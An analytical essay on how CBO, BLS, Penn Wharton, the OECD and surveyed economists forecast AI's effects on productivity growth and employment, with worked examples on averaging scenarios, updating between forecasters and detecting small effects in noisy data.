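This forecast holds AI technology fixed as well as the law. Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy* quotes a passage in which CBO attributes the gain to wider adoption of generative AI applications "currently in production". CBO expects gradual effects because businesses typically take years to integrate such technologies. But it acknowledges that AI could speed up innovation, or could merely keep it going at the pace of the past two decades.

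CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so its forecasts can leave out a large but less likely effect. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of adding 0.1 percentage points a year to growth and a 20% chance of adding 1.5. The middle outcome is 0.1, but the average is 0.38. A forecast of 0.1 could be right about the most likely effect and still give readers a poor idea of how much AI might matter.

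Other estimates vary widely. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses a framework from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In its simplest form,

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy affected × cost saving there

If AI cuts costs by 15% in 5% of the economy, the gain is 0.75%, or about 0.07 points a year over a decade, which is roughly Acemoglu's estimate. If it cuts costs by 30% in 40% of the economy, the gain is 12%. Penn Wharton bases its adoption timeline on how quickly the commercial web, cloud computing and other earlier technologies spread. The OECD expects much larger gains in the countries most exposed to AI.

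| Estimate | Extra growth per year, percentage points | Total gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| CBO | 0.1 | 1% |
| Penn Wharton | about 0.15 | 1.5% |
| OECD | 0.4–1.3 | 4–14% |

(The estimates use somewhat different measures of productivity or output, so the comparison is only rough. Karger and colleagues report the figures for Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and the OECD.)

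Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost from AI than CBO does, though he doesn't think anyone can know the right number. He was discussing a paper in which faster growth from AI can improve the federal budget if the government does nothing about the disruption, but he expects it to respond. If AI puts many people out of work, Congress will probably spend more on them, and a current-law forecast that included the extra growth but not the extra spending would be too optimistic about the deficit.

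### AI in the labor bureau's projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations. It assumes that the economy will be at full employment in the final year and that productivity and technology will progress at their historical pace. Both assumptions matter a great deal for forecasts of AI's effects.

Under the first assumption, the projections can't show mass unemployment, whatever AI does. BLS explains that if it assumed equally faster productivity growth in every industry, its method would give higher output and the same number of jobs. It could instead assume that AI raises productivity more in some industries than in others, but it says it has no data for that. The projected 5.9 million new jobs by 2035 therefore aren't evidence that AI won't reduce employment, because the projections assume that it won't.

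AI does affect how BLS divides those jobs between occupations. BLS projects 34.6% more data scientists by 2035 and 752,100 fewer jobs in office and administrative support, partly because of AI. It doesn't separate AI's effect from other causes, such as online shopping. For declining groups, the latest projections show losses similar to or smaller than those BLS projected a year earlier.

| Projected change in employment | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
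|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | −3.9% | −4.0% |
| Sales | −2.0% | −1.4% |
| Production | −1.1% | −0.4% |

The BLS projection for office work hardly changed during a year of rapid AI progress. BLS generally adjusts its projections for a new technology only when it has convincing evidence of a change. This keeps it from reacting to every new product, but its projections will probably lag if AI starts to replace many workers.

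BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* states that the assumption that technology will advance at its historical pace "has generally proven strong", partly because employers take time to adopt new technology. The factsheet gives no error figures. Even a good record would mostly come from decades when technology advanced at roughly that pace, and BLS warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before.

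BLS flagged 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as exposed to AI. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, employment in them fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the health care industry, the fall was 1.6%. At that rate, the other 17 occupations would lose about 15% of their jobs in ten years. But leaving out the fastest-growing occupation after seeing the data makes the rest look worse, and customer service jobs can also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI. The data suggest that BLS flagged the right kind of jobs, but they provide little evidence about whether it forecast the speed of job losses correctly.

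### Rapid AI progress and modest growth

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected AI to improve a lot without changing the economy much. On average, they gave a 61% chance that AI would make at least moderate progress by 2030, enough to complete almost any five-day freelance software job, among other things. They gave a 14% chance of a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Yet their median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5%, compared with typical government and private forecasts of about 2%. Their reasons included an aging population, shortages of energy and chips, and the decades that businesses took to benefit from electricity and personal computers.

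For 2050, they expected growth of 3.5% in the rapid scenario and 2.5% overall. A rough calculation with the law of total probability shows what they expected otherwise:

2.5% = 0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × x, so x ≈ 2.3%

Raising the chance of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50% would lift the overall forecast only to about 2.9%. This is approximate, since medians don't combine exactly as averages do. But within the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% range for growth ran from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues likewise find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expect it to arrive at different times.

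Correctly predicting the rise in mathematics and coding scores shows some skill at forecasting the technology. But it is weak evidence about whether growth would be 1% or 7% once such AI exists, because nobody has yet made a forecast of that kind that can be scored.

### When "no change" is the right forecast

Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on jobs and output by 2026 were right, but that is little reason to favor their forecasts for 2035, because many people who expect a dramatic change later also expected little effect by now. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Since that period runs until 2030, 4.0% unemployment in 2026 is only mild evidence against his forecast.

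Suppose one forecaster thinks large effects have a 1% chance of starting in any given year, and another thinks the chance is 10%. The first forecaster gives four years without large effects a probability of 0.99⁴ ≈ 96%, and the second gives them 0.90⁴ ≈ 66%. After four such years, someone who began by trusting both equally should give the first about a 59% chance of being right. If large effects then start in the fifth year, that outcome was ten times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. If the second forecaster had instead expected no large effects before 2028, their absence until then would give no reason to prefer the first.

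Small effects are also hard to see in the totals. CBO gives a two-thirds chance that GDP growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%, so a typical error is about 1.7 points either way. If errors in different years are independent, the average error over N years is about 1.7/√N. For an effect of e points a year to be twice that large, one needs

N = (2 × 1.7 / e)²

An effect of 1 point a year would take about 12 years to detect this way, and CBO's 0.1 points would take more than a thousand years. Studies that compare exposed and unexposed workers can detect smaller effects much sooner, but they have to rule out other causes, as the Danish study shows.

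An effect that is too small to detect can still grow quickly. If AI raised output by 0.1% in 2026, a forecast that the effect would grow by 0.1 percentage points a year would put it at 0.8% in 2033, while a forecast that it would double every year would put it at 12.8%. Both forecasts would give 0.2% for 2027, so they would get the same score in 2026 and 2027.
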